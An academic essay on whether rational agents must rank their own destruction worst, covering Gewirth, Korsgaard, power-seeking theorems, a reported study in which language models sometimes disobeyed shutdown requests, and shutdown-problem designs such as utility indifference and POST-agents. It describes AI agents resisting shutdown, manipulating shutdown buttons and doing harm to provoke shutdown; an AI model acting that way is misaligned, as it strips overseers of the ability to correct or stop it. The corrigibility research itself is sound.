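2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, in the minimal sense that I think it worth achieving. Even a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.
3. To succeed in any purpose, I need freedom, which is control over my behaviour through my own unforced choices. I also need well-being, which at its most basic level includes life and health. So I must regard both as necessary goods.
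4. I must therefore accept that I must have freedom and well-being.
5. If I denied having a right to them, I would be accepting that others may take them away, and so that I may be left without them. This contradicts step 4, so I must claim the right.
6. My only ground for claiming the right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every other agent has it too.

Most critics have attacked the steps about rights. One of them, Martin Golding, objected that a prudent agent with no interest in morality needn't talk about rights. Gewirth answers in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* with the example of a threat to the agent's life. If the agent believes that some action is necessary and sufficient to avoid the threat, and that it can take this action, it must accept that it ought to take it. Gewirth says the agent could refuse to accept this only if it weren't minimally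 rational or lacked normal motivation.

This comes close to a rational requirement of self-preservation. But Gewirth derives the "ought" from the agent's commitment to maintaining its basic well-being, which an agent that wants to die may not have. He also considers suicide permissible, as Regan (1999) notes in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, so he can't have meant that every agent must value its life above everything else.

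Regan argues that the agent may not have to value its life at all. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between projects we want to stay alive for, such as giving our children a good start, and projects that matter to us only if we happen to be alive, such as eating at every three-star restaurant in France. Regan imagines Zeke, whose only purpose is to worship the god Baal. If Baal commands only that people worship him while they live, Zeke has a purpose but no reason to prolong his life.

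Regan's second example is Joan, who wants to be dead. She needn't value being alive, even as a means, because if she weren't alive, she would already have what she wants. This is so even though she must value her ability to bring about her death, and has to be alive to have any abilities. So an agent that values a result needn't value everything it would need to act for it, because the result might come about without the agent acting.

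The same reasoning applies to incapacity. If Baal cares only that certain bodies perform certain movements, Zeke will be content for the priests to control his body through electrodes in his brain. We might reply that he should still want the power to choose, in case the electrodes fail or he comes to prefer another god. Regan answers that if Zeke chooses freely, he may succumb to weakness of will, so the electrodes may be more reliable. And if Zeke thinks that worshipping another god is an abomination, he may welcome a compulsion that prevents it.

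Regan acknowledges that Zeke is an extreme case. But Gewirth's conclusion is supposed to hold for every agent, so the example counts against it however few people resemble Zeke. The third step is far more plausible for ordinary agents, because most of their purposes depend on their being alive and able to act.

### Korsgaard and the value of humanity

Korsgaard (1992) argues in *The Sources of Normativity* that acting commits us to valuing our agency for more than its usefulness. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and they can't answer without a reason. Their reasons come from their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, teacher or citizen. Someone with no such identity would have no reasons and so couldn't act.

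Korsgaard argues that a person can give up any particular identity but needs some identity because they are human, by which she means a creature that reflects and needs reasons. Anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons must therefore value the humanity that makes it a source. In a passage reproduced by Philosophy Bits, she concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

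Regan's objection to Gewirth may also apply to this last step, because we don't always have to value the conditions of what we value. Even if we accept the step, Korsgaard doesn't treat death as the worst thing that can happen to an agent. On her view, people who violate the obligations most central to their identity are no longer who they were, and for practical purposes are dead or worse than dead.

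### The shmagency objection

Constitutivism is the view that we can derive requirements of reason from what it is to act. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues that no such derivation can be enough. The rules of chess bind only those who have a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the same is true of the requirements of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim constitutivists consider essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it can reply that it is happy performing "shmactions" instead. To show that it is making a mistake, we would need a separate reason to be an agent, and constitutivism hasn't supplied one.

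An agent facing destruction could respond in the same way. It might accept that any agent must value agency, and then ask why it should remain an agent.

In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity, including chess, is also an exercise of agency. Second, we can't stop being agents while we consider whether agency is worthwhile, as we can with chess. Weighing reasons is an exercise of agency, so a shmagent that argues with us is already an agent.

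This may show that we can't reject the standards of agency from outside, but Ferrero accepts that an agent can use those standards to decide to leave agency permanently. Someone considering suicide is still weighing reasons. If they decide on it, rationality commits them to remaining an agent only until they have carried out the decision. Ferrero adds that when agents reflect on agency itself, they may not be able to justify it.

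Another reply, *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, concedes even more. It argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. That would answer Enoch's objection to constitutivism, but a theory that doesn't need a reason to be an agent can hardly show that ceasing to be one is the worst possible outcome. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, but it claims that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

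### From valuing agency to ranking its loss last

Suppose the arguments succeed and every agent must value its capacity to act for its own sake. For someone in Parfit's position, who could die to save several people, say that saving them adds 100 to an outcome's utility and keeping the capacity to act adds 30.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Others saved, rescuer survives | 130 |
| Others saved, rescuer dies | 100 |
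| Others die, rescuer survives | 30 |
| Others die, rescuer dies | 0 |

The rescuer prefers to survive whatever happens to the others, and so values being an agent. But if only the rescuer's death can save the others, the rescuer will choose to die, because saving them is worth 100 and surviving is worth 30. Destruction would be strictly worst only if keeping the capacity to act were worth more than 100. Gewirth and Korsgaard argue that agency has value, but their arguments don't establish that it is worth more than everything else combined. Gewirth calls these goods "necessary" because no agent can act successfully without them. That doesn't make them worth more than the others' lives to the rescuer, who may have nothing left to do that matters as much once the others are safe.

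A Kantian might object to putting a number on agency. Kant held that humanity has a dignity beyond any price, and he condemned suicide. But these views are most naturally read as limiting what people may do, not as ranking what may happen to them. Someone who would never end their own life can still hope to die before the last stage of an illness, and so rank death above surviving in that condition.

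The arguments also extend to other people. Korsgaard concludes that human beings in general are valuable, and Gewirth concludes that all agents have the same rights. If an agent must value its own agency because of what agency is, then the destruction of a thousand other agents seems a greater loss than its own. Gewirth doesn't demand self-sacrifice, since his principle requires us to help others only when we can do so without comparable loss to ourselves. This allows people to put their own lives first, but it doesn't make it irrational for them to put something else first.

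## If almost any goal gives a reason to survive, is destruction the worst case?

An agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake may still have an instrumental reason to survive, because it can usually do more for its goals if it still exists. AI researchers have argued from this that advanced systems will tend to resist shutdown almost whatever their goals are. At most, the argument shows that such agents would avoid destruction. An agent can avoid an outcome without ranking it last, and most of these agents would rank something else below destruction.

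### Why survival is useful

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) considers a system deciding whether to modify itself. A change that stops the system from working would prevent it from ever promoting its goals again, and one that garbles its internal description of its goals may lead it to act in ways that don't achieve them. Omohundro calls each of these a catastrophe by the system's current standards. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later summed up the chess robot's reason for staying on. Omohundro describes these "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might be able to remove them.

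Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. His candidates are survival, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains more precisely why survival belongs on the list. A destroyed agent has no more choices to make, so only one lottery over the world's future is left. An agent that survives could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it may also have better options. Survival is therefore at least as good as destruction, and usually better.

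Tarsney acknowledges that this is somewhat idealised, because it assumes that doing nothing has the same effects as not existing. That isn't true of the paperclip agent with the overheating servers, which endanger the factory even when the agent is idle, or of a captured agent whose captors can make it work for them.

Even where the assumption holds, Tarsney compares destruction with the *best* lottery a surviving agent could choose. To show that destruction is the worst case, we would have to compare it with the *worst* thing that could happen to a surviving agent.

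An agent may prefer some changes to its goals over destruction, but prefer destruction to others. Omohundro expects a defeated military system to accept changes that preserve some of its original goals if the alternative is complete destruction. He also imagines an arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, which would make it work against what it used to want. Suppose the agent would save 100 books if left alone, 50 if its goals were partly changed and none if it were destroyed, and would burn 100 if its goals were reversed. If it cares only about the number of books, it ranks destruction third out of four. It therefore has a strong reason to protect itself, but a stronger reason to prevent its goals from being reversed.

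### Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns the informal argument into theorems. It models the agent's surroundings as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with random results. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. In the main result about shutdown, the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless run. Only where the agent ends up matters, because rewards along the way don't affect that average.

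Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken there leads back to it. In the example that Turner and colleagues use throughout, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can't reverse any of these choices. The left room has one place where the agent can stay put, and the right room has two. (The agent can also alternate between two places in the left room, but we can ignore this.) The agent can therefore settle in four places, one of which is shutdown.

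We may not know which reward function the agent will have, so Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. This resembles the relabelling argument about the coherence theorems, but they also count how many of the relabelled agents behave in a certain way.

Suppose the rewards for the four places are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, which gives 24 arrangements. Shutdown has the reward of 3 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by going somewhere else.

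The general proof pairs each arrangement in which shutdown is best with a different one in which avoiding shutdown is best. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of a place in the right room produces the second arrangement, in which the agent should go right. The arrangements favouring shutdown can therefore never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearranged reward functions, which shutdown can tie but not win. If the agent could settle in at least two places other than shutdown, then for some reward functions the arrangements favouring avoidance are a strict majority.

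Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, treating "game over" as a terminal state. By staying alive, the player can reach thousands of other long-run patterns of play. Not running straight into a ghost is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if able.

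### An avoided outcome need not be the worst

In the example with 24 arrangements, the agent avoids shutdown in 18 but ranks it last in only six of those. It also ranks shutdown first in six arrangements, because shutdown gets each reward equally often.

The more outcomes there are, the more likely an agent is to avoid destruction without ranking it worst. Suppose there are ten final outcomes, one of which is the agent's destruction, and we draw a utility for each independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and destruction is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. An agent that could choose any outcome would avoid destruction 90% of the time, because another outcome would be best, but it would rank destruction worst only 10% of the time.

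| Possible final outcomes | Destruction is best | Destruction is in between | Destruction is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

With a thousand outcomes, almost every agent avoids destruction, but almost none ranks it last. Adding ways to survive makes it more likely that at least one is better than destruction, which strengthens the case for instrumental convergence, but it also makes it more likely that at least one is worse.

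Turner and colleagues' measure of power shows the same effect. They define a state's power, roughly, as the best long-run reward the agent could get from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there. A place in the right room from which the agent can reach and keep either of two rewards has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. The lower of two draws averages only 1/3, which is less than shutdown's 1/2. The agent prefers the right room because it can choose the better reward. If somebody who wanted to harm it made the choice instead, the agent would on average do better to be shut down.

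Turner and colleagues also point out that their results about power compare two states at a time. Most reward functions might favour the left room over shutdown, and most might favour the right room over shutdown, but these need not be the same reward functions. If each group contained two-thirds of all reward functions, only a third might be in both. So an outcome can rank below each alternative under most reward functions without ranking below all of them under most reward functions, and a worst outcome must rank below all of them.

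Seeing an agent avoid destruction doesn't show that it ranks destruction last. The earlier agent that would rather be destroyed than captured has utilities of 1 for success, 0.5 for its destruction and 0 for capture. Suppose a second agent swaps the last two values. If carrying on means a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of capture, it is worth 0.9 to the first agent and 0.95 to the second. Both prefer this to destruction, so both carry on and would resist being switched off. If their only options are destruction and certain capture, the first agent chooses destruction and the second chooses capture.

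### Does the count tell us about real agents?

Critics of the theorems have mostly attacked the claim that agents will avoid shutdown, or the inference from that claim to a catastrophe for humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He describes an agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to places in the left room and 1 to places in the right room. This agent shuts itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do something else.

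The count might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged value functions, for example if its training had gone slightly differently. Thorstad replies that this depends on how agents learn their values. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three-quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

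In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad calls this problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents, although those people will be trying to give them acceptable goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In later work that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would instil different internal goals in a trained agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that seek power. Thorstad responds that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

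I think Thorstad is right that a proportion of rearrangements isn't a probability, at least until someone connects it to how training works. This applies to both columns of the table, so we can't use the 10% figure to predict how many real agents will rank destruction last, or the 90% figure to predict how many will avoid it. The figures show only that if we assume ignorance about an agent's goals, the agent is likely to avoid destruction but unlikely to rank it last.

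Thorstad's other main objection concerns how we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers could deal with the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally. But that reply gives up the original argument's assumption that the number of states determines what the agent is likely to do.

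A similar problem arises without Dreamland, because destruction covers many outcomes. Suppose five of our ten outcomes involve the agent's destruction. The best outcome is then one of those five half the time, so the agent avoids destruction only half the time. Destruction is strictly worst only if all five rank below the other five, which happens in only one of 252 possible rankings. Counting destruction as five outcomes instead of one therefore greatly weakens the argument that the agent will avoid it, and nearly eliminates the argument that the agent will rank it last.

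Tarsney's argument for survival avoids this difficulty because it doesn't involve counting states. If a surviving agent can reproduce the lottery that its destruction would bring about, destruction can't have higher expected utility than survival, however finely we describe the world. But this assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it exists in the meantime. Thorstad's shutdown-seeking agent does care, so it can't get what it wants by surviving and doing nothing.

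### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that survival, resources and so on would be useful to an agent that had them, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't provide the support it needs.

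Gallow tests the second claim with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we draw at random. The draws for different possible worlds are independent and symmetric around the same average. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. So if her only options are survival and destruction, and she has no further choices to make, she is as likely to prefer destruction as survival.

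Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, assuming that her desires for each world follow the same bell-shaped distribution. The expected utility of an uncertain act averages her desires for many worlds, and averages tend to stay near the middle. An act with a predictable result has a more extreme expected utility, so it is more often the best one available. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29% of the time.

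Gallow notes that the more predictable act is also more likely to be the worst. The distributions in the illustration are symmetrical, so the act that comes first 38% of the time also comes last 38% of the time. Gallow also suggests that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. If so, destruction is more likely than a less predictable option to be Sia's favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite.

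Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that give Sia more choices later. If she can either take a prize today or wait and choose from several others, she will probably wait, because she is likely to prefer one of the later prizes. This result is close to what Turner and colleagues prove, and the bias often favours survival.

But it doesn't always. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can therefore lead to many more choices, and Sia is biased towards that possibility even when it puts her life at risk. She is much more likely to play if she commits herself to a complete plan at the start.

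Gallow concludes that keeping one's current desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even that, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to achieve it. Even if this is right, an agent can still rank another outcome below its own destruction. The book-loving agent, which had most to fear from a change of goals, ranks the arsonist's success last because it cares about the books, and it can do so whether or not rationality requires it to protect its goals.

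### How far power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a modest version of instrumental convergence against these critics. He works with decision trees, which map an agent's choices, the chance events that follow and the final outcomes. On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

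Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial, since power is obviously useful if it just means being able to pursue your ends at no cost. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are fairly elementary but thinks the results are still informative, because they also show that an agent may accept costs and risks to gain power. Those risks could include destruction, even for an agent that ranks it last.

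Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, there might be ten outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a quarter, leaving each of the others at one-twelfth.

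An "easy to please" agent, which assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the rest, prefers the first position because it can rule out the bad outcome there and get an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 in the second. A "hard to please" agent, which assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest, prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

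If destruction is equally likely to be any of the ten outcomes, the easy-to-please agent ranks it strictly last one time in ten. The hard-to-please agent ranks it jointly last nine times in ten, because it prefers only one outcome to the rest. This is probably the strongest argument for connecting instrumental convergence with a worst-case ranking. An agent with one all-or-nothing goal may well rank nothing below destruction, but it ranks every other failure equally low. If it also cares about degrees of failure, or about harm to what it values, it can rank destruction above or below other failures.

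Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive when agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would want such power, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Instrumental convergence would be much less predictive in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so what it ranks last hardly affects its behaviour. Its lowest-ranked outcome matters more when the agent is weak and others can threaten it.

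### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured how seven language models responded when a shutdown request arrived partway through a recorded task. The models could check whether the request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions taken from real developers' work. On the second set of tasks, rates ranged from 0% for one model to 11.7% for another. When the models gave reasons, they often said that the request looked suspicious or that the task came first. Biyani and colleagues caution that these explanations don't establish the models' motives. A model that did put its task first might only be treating shutdown as an obstacle to finishing. The tests couldn't show whether a model ranked shutdown last,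 because they didn't have it choose between shutdown and outcomes it might like even less.

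## Can a coherent agent rank its own shutdown best, level or nowhere?

The relabelling argument shows that a coherent agent could rank its destruction anywhere, but it doesn't describe an agent that anyone would want to build. Researchers working on the shutdown problem have tried to design one. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the task as making an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Proposed designs include agents that want shutdown more than anything, agents that value it exactly as much as carrying on, and agents that have no preference about when it happens.

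### An agent that wants only to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such a system would shut itself down immediately if it could, so its designers would block shutdown until it had done something useful. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks.

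Suppose we give utility 1 to every outcome in which the system shuts down for good and 0 to every other outcome. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that it leads to shutdown. If doing its tasks gives the system a 95% chance of shutdown and attacking the safe gives it 20%, it does its tasks. This system ranks its own destruction best and ties all outcomes in which it exists forever for worst, including those in which it is permanently paralysed and can't reach the button.

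One of the three benefits Goldstein and Robinson claim is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as using less computing power than some threshold, and reward the system in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the system might learn to value pressing the button itself, and disconnect it so that it can keep pressing. Drawing on research on the theoretical agent AIXI, they suggest that the system might learn to value shutdown itself if all rewards were negative.

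They also expect a system whose goal is to shut down to show less of a behaviour they call entrenchment. A system that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making spares and use up resources that people need. A system that has shut down can't do anything more. It also can't wrongly believe that it has ceased to exist, since, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. This benefit is less secure if the goal is only temporary shutdown, because the system might first set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off.

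The goal's remaining benefit is that it can act as a tripwire. If people worry that a system will learn to hack, they can make hacking a way to reach the button. A system that develops the ability will then use it to shut itself down, which also alerts its overseers.

The main objection comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper about designing AI systems that cooperate with people who want to correct them. A system that values shutdown highly but can't press the shutdown button itself may deliberately do harm so that people will press it.

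Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows only that designers have to choose the obstacles carefully. If a system meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off, the designers can turn it off and change the next version so that misbehaving is a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. One option is a slow shutdown, which first reduces the system's computing power until it can't speed up the process. Developers could also use shutdown-seeking systems only to test their training methods and then deploy systems with other goals, but the deployed systems would have no tripwire.

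This reply works only if people can recover from the misbehaviour and learn from it. They can recover from disturbing pictures, but perhaps not from an attack on a power grid. Goldstein and Robinson mention that a system might regard all its copies as itself and try to destroy the world to make sure none survives. They also accept that a shutdown-seeking system may resist being given a different goal, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down.

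### Making shutdown exactly as good as carrying on

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that planned to turn against people would normally try to take control of the detonator first. If it didn't care whether it was blown up, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because dealing with it would only complicate the plan.

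Armstrong's method works even if we don't understand the AI's goals. A chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, determines whether the explosives go off. Let *U*₁ be the AI's average utility if they do and *U*₀ its average utility if they don't. We add *U*₀ − *U*₁ to the utility of every outcome with an explosion and leave the other utilities unchanged. Both averages are now *U*₀, so the AI has no reason to make the explosion more or less likely.

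When the paperclip agent thought the factory had a 75% chance of lasting with or without the agent, staying intact was worth 7.75 and destruction was worth 6, so the correction is 1.75.

| Outcome | Original utility | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent intact, factory running | 10 | 10 |
| Agent destroyed, factory running | 8 | 9.75 |
| Agent destroyed, factory gone | 0 | 1.75 |
| Agent intact, factory gone | 1 | 1 |

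Destruction is now worth 0.75 × 9.75 + 0.25 × 1.75 = 7.75, the same as staying intact. The agent's worst outcome has changed from one in which it is destroyed to one in which it survives without its factory.

The tie depends on the probabilities we used. Suppose the agent installs sprinklers that only it can operate, which raise the factory's chance of lasting to 90% if the agent stays intact. Staying intact is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while destruction is still worth 7.75. Armstrong therefore calculates a separate correction for every history that could lead up to the event, so a history with sprinklers gets a larger correction than one without them.

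Soares and colleagues apply the method to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It follows its normal utility function unless somebody has pressed the button, in which case it follows one that rewards shutting down.

They first show why a fixed reward for shutting down is unsatisfactory. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. By accepting a loss of 2 in its normal utility, the agent could change the chance of a press to either 10% or 90%. The agent will accept the loss to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is below 5.5, and to cause one if the reward is above 10.5. If the loss is just 0.1, the agent will leave the button alone only if the reward is between 9.775 and 10.025. If the agent then wins the lottery and expects to achieve far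 more by carrying on, even a reward of 10 will be too low.

Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to the agent's shutdown utility for each first action it could take. The correction equals the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. If these are 10 and 1, the correction is 9, and the agent expects 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. If it interferes with the button and its normal utility falls to 8, it expects 8 in either case. So the agent won't give up even a little normal utility to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is the same whatever the agent does next, so shutting down is still its best option.

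But the same correction gives the agent no reason to keep other machines under control. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. If the machines can stop on command, the agent expects a normal utility of 10 and a shutdown utility of 1. If they ignore commands, the agent saves some time and expects a normal utility of 10.1, but a shutdown utility of −1,000. The correction cancels the loss of shutdown utility, so the agent values the unsafe software at 10.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, and chooses it.

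The agent can also gain by arranging for bad news to trigger a shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that gives the agent a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility without a press is 10. The correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

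Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would happen if the button were not pressed might solve the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder, because it comes from the balancing that makes the method work. Goldstein and Robinson add that training an agent to have exactly balanced utilities would be much harder than training one that simply values shutdown.

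### Why ties are fragile

Thornley proves three theorems that don't assume the agent has a utility function. The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account now.
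- The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, and the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected values of these options are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If interfering has no downside for the agent, even a slight preference is enough to make it interfere.

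Thorstad objects that this ignores cases where people have asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but change its preference when someone asks it to stop. It might conclude from the request that continuing would be disastrous, or it might care about respecting what people want. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will prefer not to manipulate the shutdown button after a request, and that preference violates one of Thornley's conditions.

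Thornley doubts that training would reliably give an agent such an aversion. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of manipulation it encountered in training, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Thorstad answers that we would need to train this aversion only if the agent were already inclined to ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe. Their disagreement is about what agents will learn, so the theorem can't settle it.

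Thornley's second theorem explains why agents will rarely be neutral about shutdown. It assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options available. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything it ranks above X to Y, and prefers Y to anything it ranks below X. This is because an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference only by being indifferent, which means ranking the two options equally. Even a slight improvement to X would therefore make the agent prefer it to Y.

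Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose it always prefers more facts when two lives are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, so at most six of the 36 pairs can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

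But the theorem doesn't determine which way these preferences go. If the agent cares only about the number of facts, it prefers a short life with five facts to a long life with four, and a long life with five to a short life with four. Outcomes with early shutdown then appear throughout its ranking.

The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to adding a step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 facts at the first and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to prevent an early shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful. The theorem also covers agents that prefer to shut down early, which will make sacrifices to cause shutdown.

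### Leaving lives of different lengths unranked

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes avoiding these results by giving up completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent that makes paperclips prefers five clips to four when both lives are the same length, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many clips each contains.

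For Thornley, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. This person can't be indifferent, because pistachio would then be exactly as good as both mints, and they prefer one mint to the other. They have a preferential gap instead, which means that neither option ranks above the other or level with it. Adding chips doesn't close this gap, but a large enough change would, since the person would always choose pistachio over mint with raisins. A POST-agent's gaps never close, however many clips we add to one of the lives.

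Thornley argues that this doesn't make the agent resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent can't be certain how long it will live. Each of its real options therefore gives some chance to every length, and the agent can have preferences between such options. Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between several prizes won't give anything up to change their odds, just as you wouldn't bribe an ice cream shop's staff to bias a prize wheel if you had no preference between the flavours on it. It follows that a POST-agent never gives anything up to make a longer life more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

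Suppose the agent can either allow shutdown or spend resources on resisting it, which costs one paperclip.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Clips if shutdown is early | Clips if shutdown is late | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected clips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more clip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown.

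This works only if resisting shutdown takes resources, but Thornley thinks it almost always takes some time, energy or computing power. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. Several buttons would make such an accident much less likely to prevent shutdown.

Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent does when one action is better if its life is short and another is better if its life is long. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probabilities of different lifespans. It acts like a person who is certain that they can't change when they will die. They would still save for the future, but wouldn't spend anything on living longer.

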